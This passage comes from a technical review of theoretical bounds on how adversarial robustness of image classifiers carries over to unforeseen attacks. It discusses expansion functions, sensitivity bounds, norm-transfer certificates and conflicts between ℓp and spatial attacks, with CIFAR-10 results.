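Ye and colleagues also proved that the dependence on $s$ cannot always be removed by a better proof. For any expansion function $s$ that has a finite slope above 1 at zero and satisfies a mild condition near zero, they constructed a problem in which the best classifier's extra error is at least a constant times $s$ evaluated at its variation. The 2022 paper on attacks has only upper bounds.

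### Linear feature extractors

Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists for linear extractors, $h(x)=Wx+b$, under any data distribution, if the condition number of $W$ is at most some fixed $B$ for every extractor in the class. The condition number, $\sigma_{\max}(W)/\sigma_{\min}(W)$, is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, so it compares how much $W$ stretches the directions it stretches most and least. In this result, their Theorem 4.7, the source is an ℓp ball of radius ε₁, and the target is the union of that ball with an ℓq ball of radius ε₂.

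The distribution drops out because $h(u)-h(v)=W(u-v)$. The features move by an amount that depends on the change to the image and not on the image itself. For two ℓ2 balls, the proof is short:

- The target variation is at most $2\varepsilon_2\,\sigma_{\max}(W)$, because two points in the larger ball are at most $2\varepsilon_2$ apart and $W$ stretches no vector by more than $\sigma_{\max}$.
- The source variation is at least $2\varepsilon_1\,\sigma_{\min}(W)$.
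- Dividing gives a slope of $B\varepsilon_2/\varepsilon_1$.

For other norms, the slope depends on the number of inputs, $n$, because the corner of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from the centre. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so $\sqrt n$ is 55.4. With the usual training radii, the theorem gives a slope of 3.48$B$ from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ and 55.4$B$ from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. These slopes are of little use when $B$ is large, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small.

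However, the theorem doesn't need $B$. Its proof bounds source variation from below using the direction that $W$ stretches least. But variation is a maximum, so it depends on the direction that moves the features most. The following argument, which is not in the paper, uses that direction throughout.

Two points in an ℓp ball of radius ε can differ by any vector whose ℓp norm is at most 2ε. (This ignores the limits of 0 and 1 on pixel values.) The variation of a linear extractor over the ball is therefore exactly

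$$\mathcal{V}(h,N)=2\varepsilon\,\|W\|_{p\to2},\qquad \|W\|_{p\to2}=\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le1}\|W\delta\|_2.$$

The operator norm $\|W\|_{p\to2}$ is the farthest that a change of ℓp size 1 can move the features. The variation over the union of two balls around the same image is the larger of the two balls' variations, because the change that moves the features farthest can also be made in the opposite direction.

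It remains to compare the two operator norms. If a change has ℓq norm at most 1, its ℓp norm is at most some constant $c$. When $p<q$, this constant is $n^{1/p-1/q}$, and otherwise it is 1. Dividing the change by $c$ makes it small enough for the ℓp norm, and because $W$ is linear, this divides the movement of the features by $c$ too. Hence $\|W\|_{q\to2}\le c\,\|W\|_{p\to2}$, and

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)\ \le\ \max\Big(1,\ \frac{c\,\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1}\Big)\,\mathcal{V}(h,S).$$

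This is a linear expansion function for every $W$, whatever its condition number. When the attack changes from ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 to ℓ∞ changes of size 8/255, the constant $c$ is $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, so the slope is at most 55.4 × (8/255)/0.5 ≈ 3.48. For the opposite change, $c$ is 1 and the slope is at most 0.5/(8/255) ≈ 15.9.

Both ceilings are attainable. A feature that spreads its weight evenly over all the pixel values reaches 3.48, because an ℓ∞ attack can push every value in the harmful direction at once. A feature equal to one pixel value reaches 15.9, because an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on that value and change it by 0.5, compared with 8/255 for an ℓ∞ attack.

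The same two features show how target variation can rise while source variation falls. In this example, the source attack allows ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, and the target attack also allows ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The single-pixel feature, with weight 1, has a variation of 1.0 under both attacks. Replacing it with an evenly spread feature whose weight vector has length 0.5 halves source variation to 0.5 but raises target variation to 1.74. The guarantee still holds because the new target variation is exactly at its ceiling, which fell from 3.48 to 1.74. Target variation could rise because the single-pixel feature was well below the old ceiling.

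In an appendix, Dai and colleagues measured the slope for 100 random linear extractors at a time, on synthetic data with source radius 0.01 and target radius 0.05. With 25 inputs, the slopes from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ were between 20.67 and 21.69, against a ceiling of 25. With 100 inputs, the slope was 39.09, against a ceiling of 50. When source and target use the same norm, the formula gives a ratio of exactly 5 for every extractor, and the measured slopes ran from 4.87 to 5.02. Where the slope exceeded 5, the search for the farthest pair must have missed a little of the source variation, even though linear functions are easy to search.

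### Slopes measured on neural networks

To see whether trained networks behave similarly, Dai and colleagues trained 15 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source attack, some with a variation penalty and some without. They saved each network every ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and at its best epoch, which made 315 checkpoints per source. They measured source and target variation at the logits of every checkpoint and drew the lowest line through the origin that had no checkpoint above it. They did the same for 300 untrained networks with random weights.

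| Source | Target | Slope, trained networks | Slope, random networks | Ceiling for linear extractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Source plus ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Source plus ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.12 | 13.43 | 3.48 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.14 | 1.18 | 2 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv, 0.05 | 1.29 | – | – |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv, 0.05 | 14.32 | – | – |

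In every case, a line with a finite slope lies above the points, even for the warping attack StAdv, which no theorem covers even with linear extractors. Slopes were similar when Dai and colleagues measured variation just before the final fully connected layers. These results are encouraging, but such a line exists for any finite set of points with positive source variation, so the evidence lies in the size of the slope and how the points behave near zero. The 315 checkpoints come from only 15 training runs, so they are far from independent.

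The ℓ∞ source looks much better than the ℓ2 source. Its slopes are all below 2, and adding ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 never increased the measured variation. This gives a slope of 1.00, the lowest possible when the target contains the source. With an ℓ2 source, variation can grow much more, with slopes of 14 to 16 when the attack changes to ℓ∞ or StAdv.

Dai and colleagues suggest that networks have linear expansion functions because they are piecewise linear. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and behaves linearly in each. If the source and target balls around an image both lay inside one piece, the linear results would apply, and the ratio would be exactly 2 in both cases where only the radius doubles, but the measured slopes are 1.72 and 1.14. From ℓ2 to ℓ∞, the measured slope is 16.12, more than four times what any linear extractor could produce. So piecewise linearity can't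 explain the slopes by itself, unless the measurements are very inaccurate.

The variation estimates may be somewhat off. In training, Dai and colleagues searched for the farthest pair with ten steps of 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.075 for ℓ2. If they measured variation with the same settings, the ℓ∞ search could move a pixel value by at most 20/255, which is enough to cross the source ball (16/255 wide) but not the target ball (32/255 wide). For a linear feature and a random starting point, the search in the target ball would reach 13.75/255 from the centre on average instead of 16/255. The measured ratio would then be 13.75/8 = 1.72, which is the slope they report. The match could well be a coincidence, because networks aren't linear and the slope comes from the most extreme checkpoint. For the two ℓ2 balls, the same reasoning gives about 1.4, still above the measured 1.14.

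The steep slope from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ has two possible explanations. Networks may be flatter inside the ℓ2 ball than beyond it, like the ReLU example, or the search may have underestimated the ℓ2 variation, which would inflate every ratio that divides by it. The random networks suggest that the search is at least partly responsible, because their slope of 13.43 is also far above the linear ceiling even though no training has made them flat near the data.

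For the two targets that combine balls of different shapes, Dai and colleagues made a further approximation by taking the larger of the two balls' variations as the variation of the union. This is exact for linear extractors, but in a network the two points whose features are farthest apart may lie in different balls, and the true variation can be up to twice as large.

### One straight line fits StAdv badly

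Dai and colleagues measured variation in 60 ResNet-18 networks trained against StAdv at a bound of 0.03, which they used as the source attack. The lowest valid lines bounding target variation in terms of source variation had slopes of 2.80 for StAdv at 0.05, 3.64 for ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, and 28.61 for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. None of the lines fit tightly, because the ratio of target to source variation was much higher for networks with source variation near zero, and a line steep enough to cover those networks is far too high for the rest. Dai and colleagues suggest using two straight pieces instead, with the steeper one near zero.

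A steep curve is a problem here because a variation penalty pushes networks towards zero source variation. If the ratio keeps growing as source variation shrinks, lowering source variation gives less and less protection against the target. In the worst case it gives none, as with Ye and colleagues' uninformative features.

A bent curve also can't be the smallest expansion function for the whole class when the features are logits. Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by any positive constant multiplies its source and target variation by the same constant. So if one network's target variation is 28 times its source variation, the class contains networks with that ratio at every level of source variation. The smallest expansion function must then be a straight line whose slope is the highest ratio in the class. If the ratios have no upper limit, no expansion function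 exists. A bend in the measured points reflects the networks that a particular training method tends to produce, and rescaling their logits would remove it.

### Predicted and measured losses

With a slope $k$, the bound becomes a prediction of the highest loss that the target attack should be able to cause:

$$\text{predicted ceiling}=L_S(f)+\sqrt2\,k\,\mathcal{V}(h,S).$$

Here ρ = √2 for cross-entropy, and σ = 1 because the features are the logits. Dai and colleagues computed this ceiling for four ResNet-18 networks and compared it with the loss they measured under each target attack. Their tables do not list the slopes, but each slope is the predicted ceiling minus the source loss, divided by √2 times the source variation. For the first row below, this gives (12.85 − 0.93)/(√2 × 4.90) = 1.72.

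| Source, and source variation | Target | Recovered slope | Predicted ceiling | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4.90 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
| ℓ∞, 4.90 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| ℓ∞, 4.90 | StAdv | 1.29 | 9.87 | 5.13 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty, 0.98 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 1.72 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty, 0.98 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| ℓ∞ with penalty, 0.98 | StAdv | 1.29 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
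| ℓ2, 0.78 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.2 | 18.52 | 2.65 |
| ℓ2, 0.78 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.15 | 1.91 | **1.93** |
| ℓ2, 0.78 | StAdv | 14.4 | 16.51 | 12.26 |
| ℓ2 with penalty, 0.20 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 16.0 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2 with penalty, 0.20 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.10 | 1.16 | **1.51** |
| ℓ2 with penalty, 0.20 | StAdv | 14.2 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

The recovered slopes match the plotted slopes to within the rounding of the published values, so the predictions come from the fitted lines.

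Most of the upper bounds are far above the measured increases in loss. Doubling the ℓ∞ radius raised the ordinary ℓ∞ network's loss by 1.51, while the bound was 11.92. Changing the attack from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ raised the loss by 2.01, while the bound was 17.88. The measured losses may be slightly too low, since attacks can miss the worst version of an input, but that can't account for differences of this size.

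Dai and colleagues attribute the looseness for ℓ∞ targets mainly to the straight line, which lies further above the checkpoints as source variation grows. They suggest a logarithmic curve might do better. It would fit these networks more closely, but it could not hold for the whole class because of the rescaling argument.

Predictions for StAdv are closer to the measured values, at least for the ordinary networks. For the ordinary network trained on ℓ2 changes, the predicted rise was 15.87 and the measured rise was 11.62. An average loss of 12.26 means the network is often confidently wrong, and in such cases the Lipschitz step in the proof adds little slack to the bound.

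The ceilings are a poor guide to which attack is most dangerous. For all four networks, the ℓ∞ target has the highest ceiling, but StAdv caused the highest loss. The ℓ2 target, however, has both the lowest ceiling and the lowest loss for every network.

Dai and colleagues point out that the predictions are generally closer for networks with a penalty. This is partly because reducing source variation to a fifth also reduces the term added to the source loss to a fifth. With a smaller term, the prediction has less room to be too high, but also less margin against being too low.

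That error occurs in the two rows where the attack goes from ℓ2 changes of size 0.5 to size 1. The measured loss exceeds the ceiling in both, by 0.02 for the ordinary network and 0.35 for the penalized one. The published tables give only the size of the difference, so these rows look like the two most accurate predictions. Of the twelve ceilings, only these two are below 2.30, the loss from uniform guessing, so the ceiling was too low in every case where it would have guaranteed a lower loss than guessing.

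The variation bound holds for every model, so the error must come from the estimate of target variation. We can use the measured losses to see roughly how large that error is. The penalized network's average loss was 0.85 on images attacked at radius 0.5 and 1.51 on images attacked at radius 1, a difference of 0.66. With ρ = √2, the logits of the two attacked versions of each image must be at least 0.66/√2 = 0.47 apart on average. Both versions lie inside the larger ball, so true target variation is at least 0.47, however well the attacks searched. The fitted line gives no more than 1.14 × 0.20 = 0.23. For the ordinary network, the same calculation gives at least 0.91, compared with 0.89 from the line.

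The PGD search and the sample of networks could each have made the line too low. The search can only underestimate variation. If it misses more in the larger ball than in the smaller one, for example because its steps are too short to cross the larger ball, the slope comes out too low. The line covers only the 315 checkpoints used to draw it, so another network may lie above it. If the penalized network was one of those checkpoints, sampling can't be the cause, and the search must have found less than half of that network's target variation. Gradient search on a sample of networks can't provide a guaranteed ceiling, which would need an upper estimate of variation and a slope proved for every network in the class.

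## Bounds for attacks that do not contain each other, and limits on any bound

The variation bound assumes that the target threat model contains the source, but most new attacks don't contain the old ones. Dai and colleagues (2025) bounded the difference in loss between any two attacks on the same model. They wanted to update a deployed model whenever someone discovers a new attack, without losing robustness to the earlier ones.

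### The two-attack bound

Their bound uses sensitivity, which measures how far the features move from those of the clean input:

$$\mathcal{R}(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{u\in N(x)}\|h(u)-h(x)\|_2\Big].$$

Variation is the largest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an input, averaged over inputs. Sensitivity is the same average with one of the two versions fixed as the clean input. It can't exceed variation, because the clean input is itself an allowed version.

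Let $h$ be the whole network, so that the features are the logits, and call the two threat models $N_1$ and $N_2$, with $N_1$ causing the higher loss. Suppose the loss is ρ-Lipschitz in the logits and always lies between 0 and $M$. Draw $m$ inputs independently and write $\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ for the sensitivity averaged over them. Theorem 3.1 of the 2025 paper then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

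$$L_{N_1}(h)-L_{N_2}(h)\ \le\ \rho\big(\hat{\mathcal{R}}(h,N_1)+\hat{\mathcal{R}}(h,N_2)\big)+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The theorem adapts a result from *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022), in which Nern, Georgi and colleagues compared a model's loss under one attack with its loss on clean inputs. The proof has four steps.

1. For each input $x_i$, let $D_i$ be the highest loss under $N_1$ minus the highest loss under $N_2$. The expected value of $D_i$ is the gap on the left. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expected value, so the gap is at most the average of the $D_i$ plus the square-root term.

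2. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the versions of $x_i$ with the highest loss under the two attacks. Because the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, $D_i\le\rho\|h(u_i)-h(v_i)\|_2$.

3. By the triangle inequality, the distance between two points is at most the length of a detour through a third. Going by way of the clean logits gives
$$\|h(u_i)-h(v_i)\|_2\le\|h(u_i)-h(x_i)\|_2+\|h(v_i)-h(x_i)\|_2.$$

4. The points $u_i$ and $v_i$ have the highest loss but may not be the farthest from the clean logits. Replacing each with the farthest allowed version can only increase the sum, and averaging over inputs gives the two sensitivities.

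The proof needs no containment because both attacks start from the same clean input.

In the earlier two-class example, the source attack could move $t$ by up to 0.5 and the target attack by up to 1, and each bound was twice a distance along $t$. The two-attack bound is therefore 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3.0, compared with 4.0 for the variation bound, 1.0 for the Hausdorff bound and 0.19 for the true gap. If both attacks can only lower $t$, the variation bound falls to 2.0, which is below the two-attack bound of 3.0.

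### Which parts of the bound are needed

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a model fixed before the sample is drawn, which rules out the training images because the weights depend on them. A network trained with a penalty on sensitivity will probably be less sensitive on those images than on new ones, so the average has to come from held-out images. Skipping the first step and applying the other three to the whole population gives $L_{N_1}(h)-L_{N_2}(h)\le\rho(\mathcal{R}(h,N_1)+\mathcal{R}(h,N_2))$ for every model. This bound has no sampling term and doesn't require the loss to have a ceiling $M$, so it also covers cross-entropy.

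The proof also contains a small error in the square-root term from Hoeffding's inequality, which is proportional to the width of the range in which each $D_i$ can lie. Nern and colleagues subtract the clean loss from the loss under attack, so their difference lies between 0 and $M$, a range of width $M$. With two attacks, $D_i$ can lie between $-M$ and $M$, because some images are harder under one attack and some under the other. This range has width $2M$, which doubles the term. For a loss between 0 and 1, 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, the term rises from 0.014 to 0.027, which is small compared with the rest of the bound.

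The theorem is still true as printed, because one of its two sensitivities is unnecessary. The following argument is not in the paper. An attacker who may leave the image alone can always achieve at least the clean loss, $L_0(h)$. So for any source $S$ and target $T$,

$$L_T(h)-L_S(h)\ \le\ L_T(h)-L_0(h)\ \le\ \rho\,\mathcal{R}(h,T).$$

The second inequality is Nern and colleagues' result for the target attack, without its sampling term. Their finite-sample version has the correct width $M$, and adding the source sensitivity to it gives Theorem 3.1. In the two-class example, the bound falls from 3.0 to 2.0. Since sensitivity never exceeds variation, the same argument strengthens the 2022 bound and removes its containment assumption. The argument fails only if the source attacker must change the image, for example by always adding some snow.

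Dai and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that penalizing sensitivity to one attack will make a model more resilient to unforeseen ones, since the penalty lowers one of the two sensitivities in the bound. But a penalty on the source attack lowers the source sensitivity, and the bound holds without that term. The bound does need the target sensitivity, which nothing in the theorem connects to the source sensitivity. In the earlier ReLU example, source sensitivity is zero but target sensitivity is 0.5. Training for an unknown target therefore still requires an expansion function or some other link between the two.

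The theorem is more useful once the defender knows both attacks and can measure and penalize both sensitivities directly during training. But it compares two attacks on one model, and fine-tuning on a new attack produces a different model. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't extend to comparisons between models, so the theorem doesn't bound how much robustness to an old attack a model loses during an update.

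### From clean loss to union loss

Corollary 3.2 bounds the difference between the clean loss and the loss when the attacker may use either attack. Its right-hand side is the same as in Theorem 3.1, and here the sampling term has the correct width because the difference can't be negative. The sum is again larger than necessary. For each image, the farthest version under the union comes from one of the two attacks, so the larger of the two distances is enough. The proof obtains this maximum and then replaces it with the sum, which can be up to twice as large.

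Dai and colleagues checked the corollary on wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 changes of size 0.5. They fine-tuned these networks for 25 more epochs to add robustness to StAdv, using either no penalty, a penalty on sensitivity, or a penalty on how far random noise moves the logits. They plotted the gap between union loss and clean loss against the sum of the two sensitivities and reported a visible correlation, but gave no coefficient. The gap and the sum were both much lower with a penalty.

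This is modest support for the theory, because successive epochs of three training runs are far from independent and changes in the scale of the logits could move both quantities together. Both quantities also rose during fine-tuning in all three runs, so the gap alone would not have shown whether a model was improving or deteriorating. In the runs with a penalty, union loss and clean loss both fell, but clean loss fell faster. Without a penalty, union loss rose while clean loss fell.

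### Sensitivity in a pretrained network

Theorem 3.1 also has a version for features before the last layer. If $h(x)=Wg(x)$, where $g$ gives the features and $W$ is the matrix of the last layer, the bound uses the sensitivities of $g$ multiplied by a norm of $W$. If distance between logits is Euclidean, the norm is the largest singular value of $W$, and the constant for cross-entropy is √2. If distance is the largest change in any one logit, the norm is the length of the longest row of $W$, and the constant is 2. The second choice gives a tighter bound when the rows point in similar directions, because the largest singular value can then be much greater than the length of any row.

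Nern and colleagues developed the feature-level form for pretrained networks. Practitioners often freeze such a network's features and train only a new last layer for another task. They can measure the features' sensitivity on unlabelled images before choosing that task. To test the bound, Nern and colleagues took networks that others had adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, and fitted new last layers for three tasks, including Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and Intel Image (photographs of scenery). The bounds in the table are twice the length of the longest row of $W$ times the sensitivity.

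| Pretraining data | New task | Rise in loss under attack | Feature sensitivity | Bound on the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.80 | 2.11 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 0.47 | 1.05 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 4.14 | 15.7 | 60 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 9.4 | 53.2 | 213 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 0.14 | 2.75 | 7.7 |

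The bounds are 12 to 55 times larger than the measured rises in loss. Sensitivity was still highest in the two cases where robustness largely disappeared on the new task. It was less reliable among the other cases. For example, the ImageNet features on Intel Image had the third-highest sensitivity but the smallest rise in loss.

Penalizing large weights in the last layer reduced the rise in five of the six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth. For CIFAR-100 features on CIFAR-10, the rise fell from 0.74 to 0.46. But smaller weights also shrink the logits, so part of this drop may only reflect the logits' smaller scale.

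Their second theorem avoids the problem of scale. An image's classification is robust if, for every wrong class $j$, no allowed change moves the features farther than

$$\frac{h(x)_y-h(x)_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the margin over class $j$, and the denominator is how fast that margin can change as the features move. Multiplying $W$ by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. When CIFAR-100 features were used for CIFAR-10, 13.4% of test images met this condition and 42.2% withstood the attack. When ImageNet features were used for Intel Image, 56.2% met it and 85.3% withstood the attack. Every image that met the condition withstood the attack. However, the feature distances came from gradient search, so the measured condition predicts robustness well but does not prove it.

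### Certificates that carry over between norms

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer for a given image. For attacks that cap the size of a change, a certificate against one attack can imply a certificate against another. These implied certificates are the clearest case of a guarantee against an attack that the defender never considered.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, showed that certificates for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together imply one for every ℓp norm in between. Consider a linear classifier that keeps its answer for all changes of ℓ1 size up to ε₁ and all changes of ℓ∞ size up to ε∞. Let $w$ be the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of a rival, and let μ be the margin between their scores. A short argument gives the ℓ2 case:

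- An ℓ1 attacker can reduce the margin by $\varepsilon_1\|w\|_\infty$, and an ℓ∞ attacker can reduce it by $\varepsilon_\infty\|w\|_1$. Both amounts are at most μ.
- For any vector, $\|w\|_2^2\le\|w\|_1\|w\|_\infty$, so $\|w\|_2\le\mu/\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.
- An ℓ2 attacker with radius $r$ can reduce the margin by $r\|w\|_2$, which is at most μ if $r\le\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_\infty}$.

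Croce and Hein derived the exact radius for every $p$. When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, it is $\varepsilon_1^{1/p}\,\varepsilon_\infty^{1-1/p}$. The inputs that a linear classifier assigns to one class form a convex set. If that set contains both the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, it also contains every line segment between them, and a fairly large ℓ2 ball fits inside the resulting shape.

The radius doesn't depend on the number of pixels. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein used ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255, which give a safe ℓ2 radius of 0.125. Without linearity, the safety of both balls guarantees a radius of only 0.037. Theories that convert between norms directly usually lose more. For example, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends its ℓ2 analysis to other norms, losing a factor of up to the square root of the input dimension, which is 55 for CIFAR images.

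A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the formula holds only within the linear piece around each image. Croce and Hein therefore added a training penalty that pushes both the decision boundaries and the edges of the pieces away from each training image, in ℓ1 and in ℓ∞ distance. They then used separate verification tools to check the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. On CIFAR-10, they certified 35.4% of test images against all three. No other training method they tried, including adversarial training on all three attacks, exceeded 2%. However, clean accuracy was only 53.0%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training, even though the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii were only a fifth and a quarter of the usual training bounds.

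A certificate for one norm carries over much less well. Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) point out in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* that a model certified as robust to ℓ∞ changes may have no certified robustness to ℓ2 changes. Their multi-norm training method achieved 25.8% union robustness on CIFAR-10. On attacks outside the training norms, it achieved 6.8% for geometric changes and 16.0% for patches. The argument for linear classifiers relies on an inequality between norms, and no such inequality relates warping or recolouring an image to an ℓp ball.

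### Learning from the attacker

A defender who can't relate the target attack to a known one might still learn about it by interacting with the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied what a learner can achieve without a description of the perturbation set. They considered three kinds of access: a perfect attack oracle, which either finds a successful attack on a given example or confirms that none exists; an attack program that sometimes misses successful attacks; and a real attacker, where the learner updates its predictor after each successful attack.

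With a perfect oracle, the learner can simply go through the training examples and ask the oracle to attack each one. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner updates its predictor on the altered example, and it stops after a full pass in which every attack fails. The process must end because each successful attack is a mistake by the learner, and the number of mistakes is limited by the Littlestone dimension of the class of predictors, which is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that sees examples one at a time. The number of training examples needed grows in proportion to this dimension, and the number of oracle queries grows with its square. A more elaborate algorithm needs far fewer examples for many classes, but it makes many more queries.

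These guarantees hold for every perturbation set, but they assume that some predictor in the class withstands all allowed changes. If no predictor does, Montasser and colleagues guarantee only a result close to the best the class allows.

They also proved that the learner can't avoid making some queries. For any class, they fixed one data distribution and built many possible perturbation sets, each derived from a different threshold in the class. (A threshold classifier on a line gives one label below a cut-off and the other above it.) The clean data are the same in every case, so even a learner that knows the data distribution perfectly must query to find out which set applies. If the class contains $k$ thresholds, the learner needs at least $\tfrac12\log_2(k-1)$ queries, or about ten for a million thresholds. This makes precise the earlier point that more training data can't close the threat-model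 gap.

The third kind of access resembles a deployed system that receives updates. Montasser and colleagues proved that the total number of successful attacks can be kept at or below the Littlestone dimension, whatever the attacker does. This guarantee is of little practical use for neural networks, because even linear classifiers on real-valued inputs contain infinitely many thresholds, which makes their Littlestone dimension infinite. Montasser and colleagues also describe their methods as perhaps not easy to implement.

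Most theory from 2025 and 2026 still requires some knowledge of the attack. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) defines learnability for a class of predictors and a given perturbation map. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses two perturbation sets, but only to make the standard easier to meet, by comparing the learner's loss under the actual set with the best loss achievable under a larger one. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) comes closer because its certificates allow the attack radius to differ between training and testing. They cover attacks of unexpected strength on linear models, but not new kinds of attack. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) transfers certificates to an unknown distribution of changes, but the changes are random.

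### Attacks that conflict

The assumption that some predictor withstands every allowed change can fail even when each attack is easy to resist alone. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved this for a simple classification problem. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, and each is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean $y\eta$, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for some constant α.

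Suppose $d$ = 10,000, α = 2 and $p_0$ = 0.95, so η = 0.02. An ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04, and an ℓ1 attacker may make changes whose absolute sizes total at most 2. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ is right 95% of the time under the ℓ∞ attack, because a change of 0.04 can't alter the sign of $x_0$. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right about 97.6% of the time under the ℓ1 attack, because a total change of 2 barely affects a sum with mean 200 and standard deviation 100.

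No classifier can resist both attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong label, which gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under that label. The ℓ1 attacker spends the whole budget on reversing the sign of $x_0$. The attacked inputs then look like this:

| Correct label | Attack | $x_0$ indicates | Weak features indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
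| +1 | ℓ∞ | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | ℓ∞ | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | ℓ1 | −1 | +1 |

The first two rows have the same distribution but opposite correct labels, and so do the last two. Any answer that is right in one row of a pair is wrong in the other, so every classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%. Stronger attacks could only lower the sum. The average error under the two threat models is therefore at least 50%. A classifier that always gives the same answer achieves this minimum.

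This doesn't contradict the bounds on the rise in loss, but it limits what they can guarantee. Let $S$ be the ℓ∞ attack and $T$ the ℓ1 attack, and let $e$ be the share of inputs for which some version in $S(x)$ has a margin of γ or less. Error under $S$ is at most $e$, so error under $T$ is at least $1-e$. The ramp-loss form of the bound, with target sensitivity in place of variation, says that error under $T$ is at most $e+\sqrt2\,\mathcal{R}(h,T)/\gamma$. Combining the two gives

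$$\mathcal{R}(h,T)\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma\,(1-2e)}{\sqrt2}.$$

If $e$ is 5%, target sensitivity is at least 0.64γ, regardless of how the model was trained. A penalty can reduce it below this bound only by shrinking the source margins or lowering source accuracy.

An expansion function exists for linear features in this problem, but its slope, by the earlier formula, is 2/0.04 = 50, which is too large to help. A model can have very low variation under the ℓ∞ attack and still have 50 times as much under the ℓ1 attack, which is enough to change its answers. Any model with 5% error under the source attack has at least 95% error under the target, so a formula that used only measurements under the source attack to guarantee low error under every target would be false here. A useful guarantee has to restrict the targets or use some fact about the data that rules out this kind of conflict.

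Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or translations. Here $x_0$ is normally distributed around $y$, and the spatial attacker can move it to any of $N$ positions among the weak features, where a classifier can't tell which position holds $x_0$. The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. With 49 positions (moving an image by up to three pixels in each direction) and at least 200 weak features, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%. Tramèr and Boneh estimated numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

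The conflict is much milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and ℓ1 changes of 2000/255. A network trained only on ℓ∞ reached 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained only on ℓ1 reached 66.2% under its own. If the attacks didn't conflict, one network could achieve up to 66.2% union accuracy. Training on the stronger of the two attacks for each image gave 61.1%. For ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and translations, the maximum was 71.0% and training gave 65.7%. Resisting both attacks therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points in each case, although limits of the training method may account for some of the loss.

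Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distribution is much simpler than real data and doesn't necessarily show that such failures are inevitable. They suggest that networks rely on superficial statistics with similar properties. Their worst result was on handwritten digits, where training on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy. This was partly a training failure, because the network learned to hide its gradients from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and so appeared robust until attacks that don't use gradients broke it.

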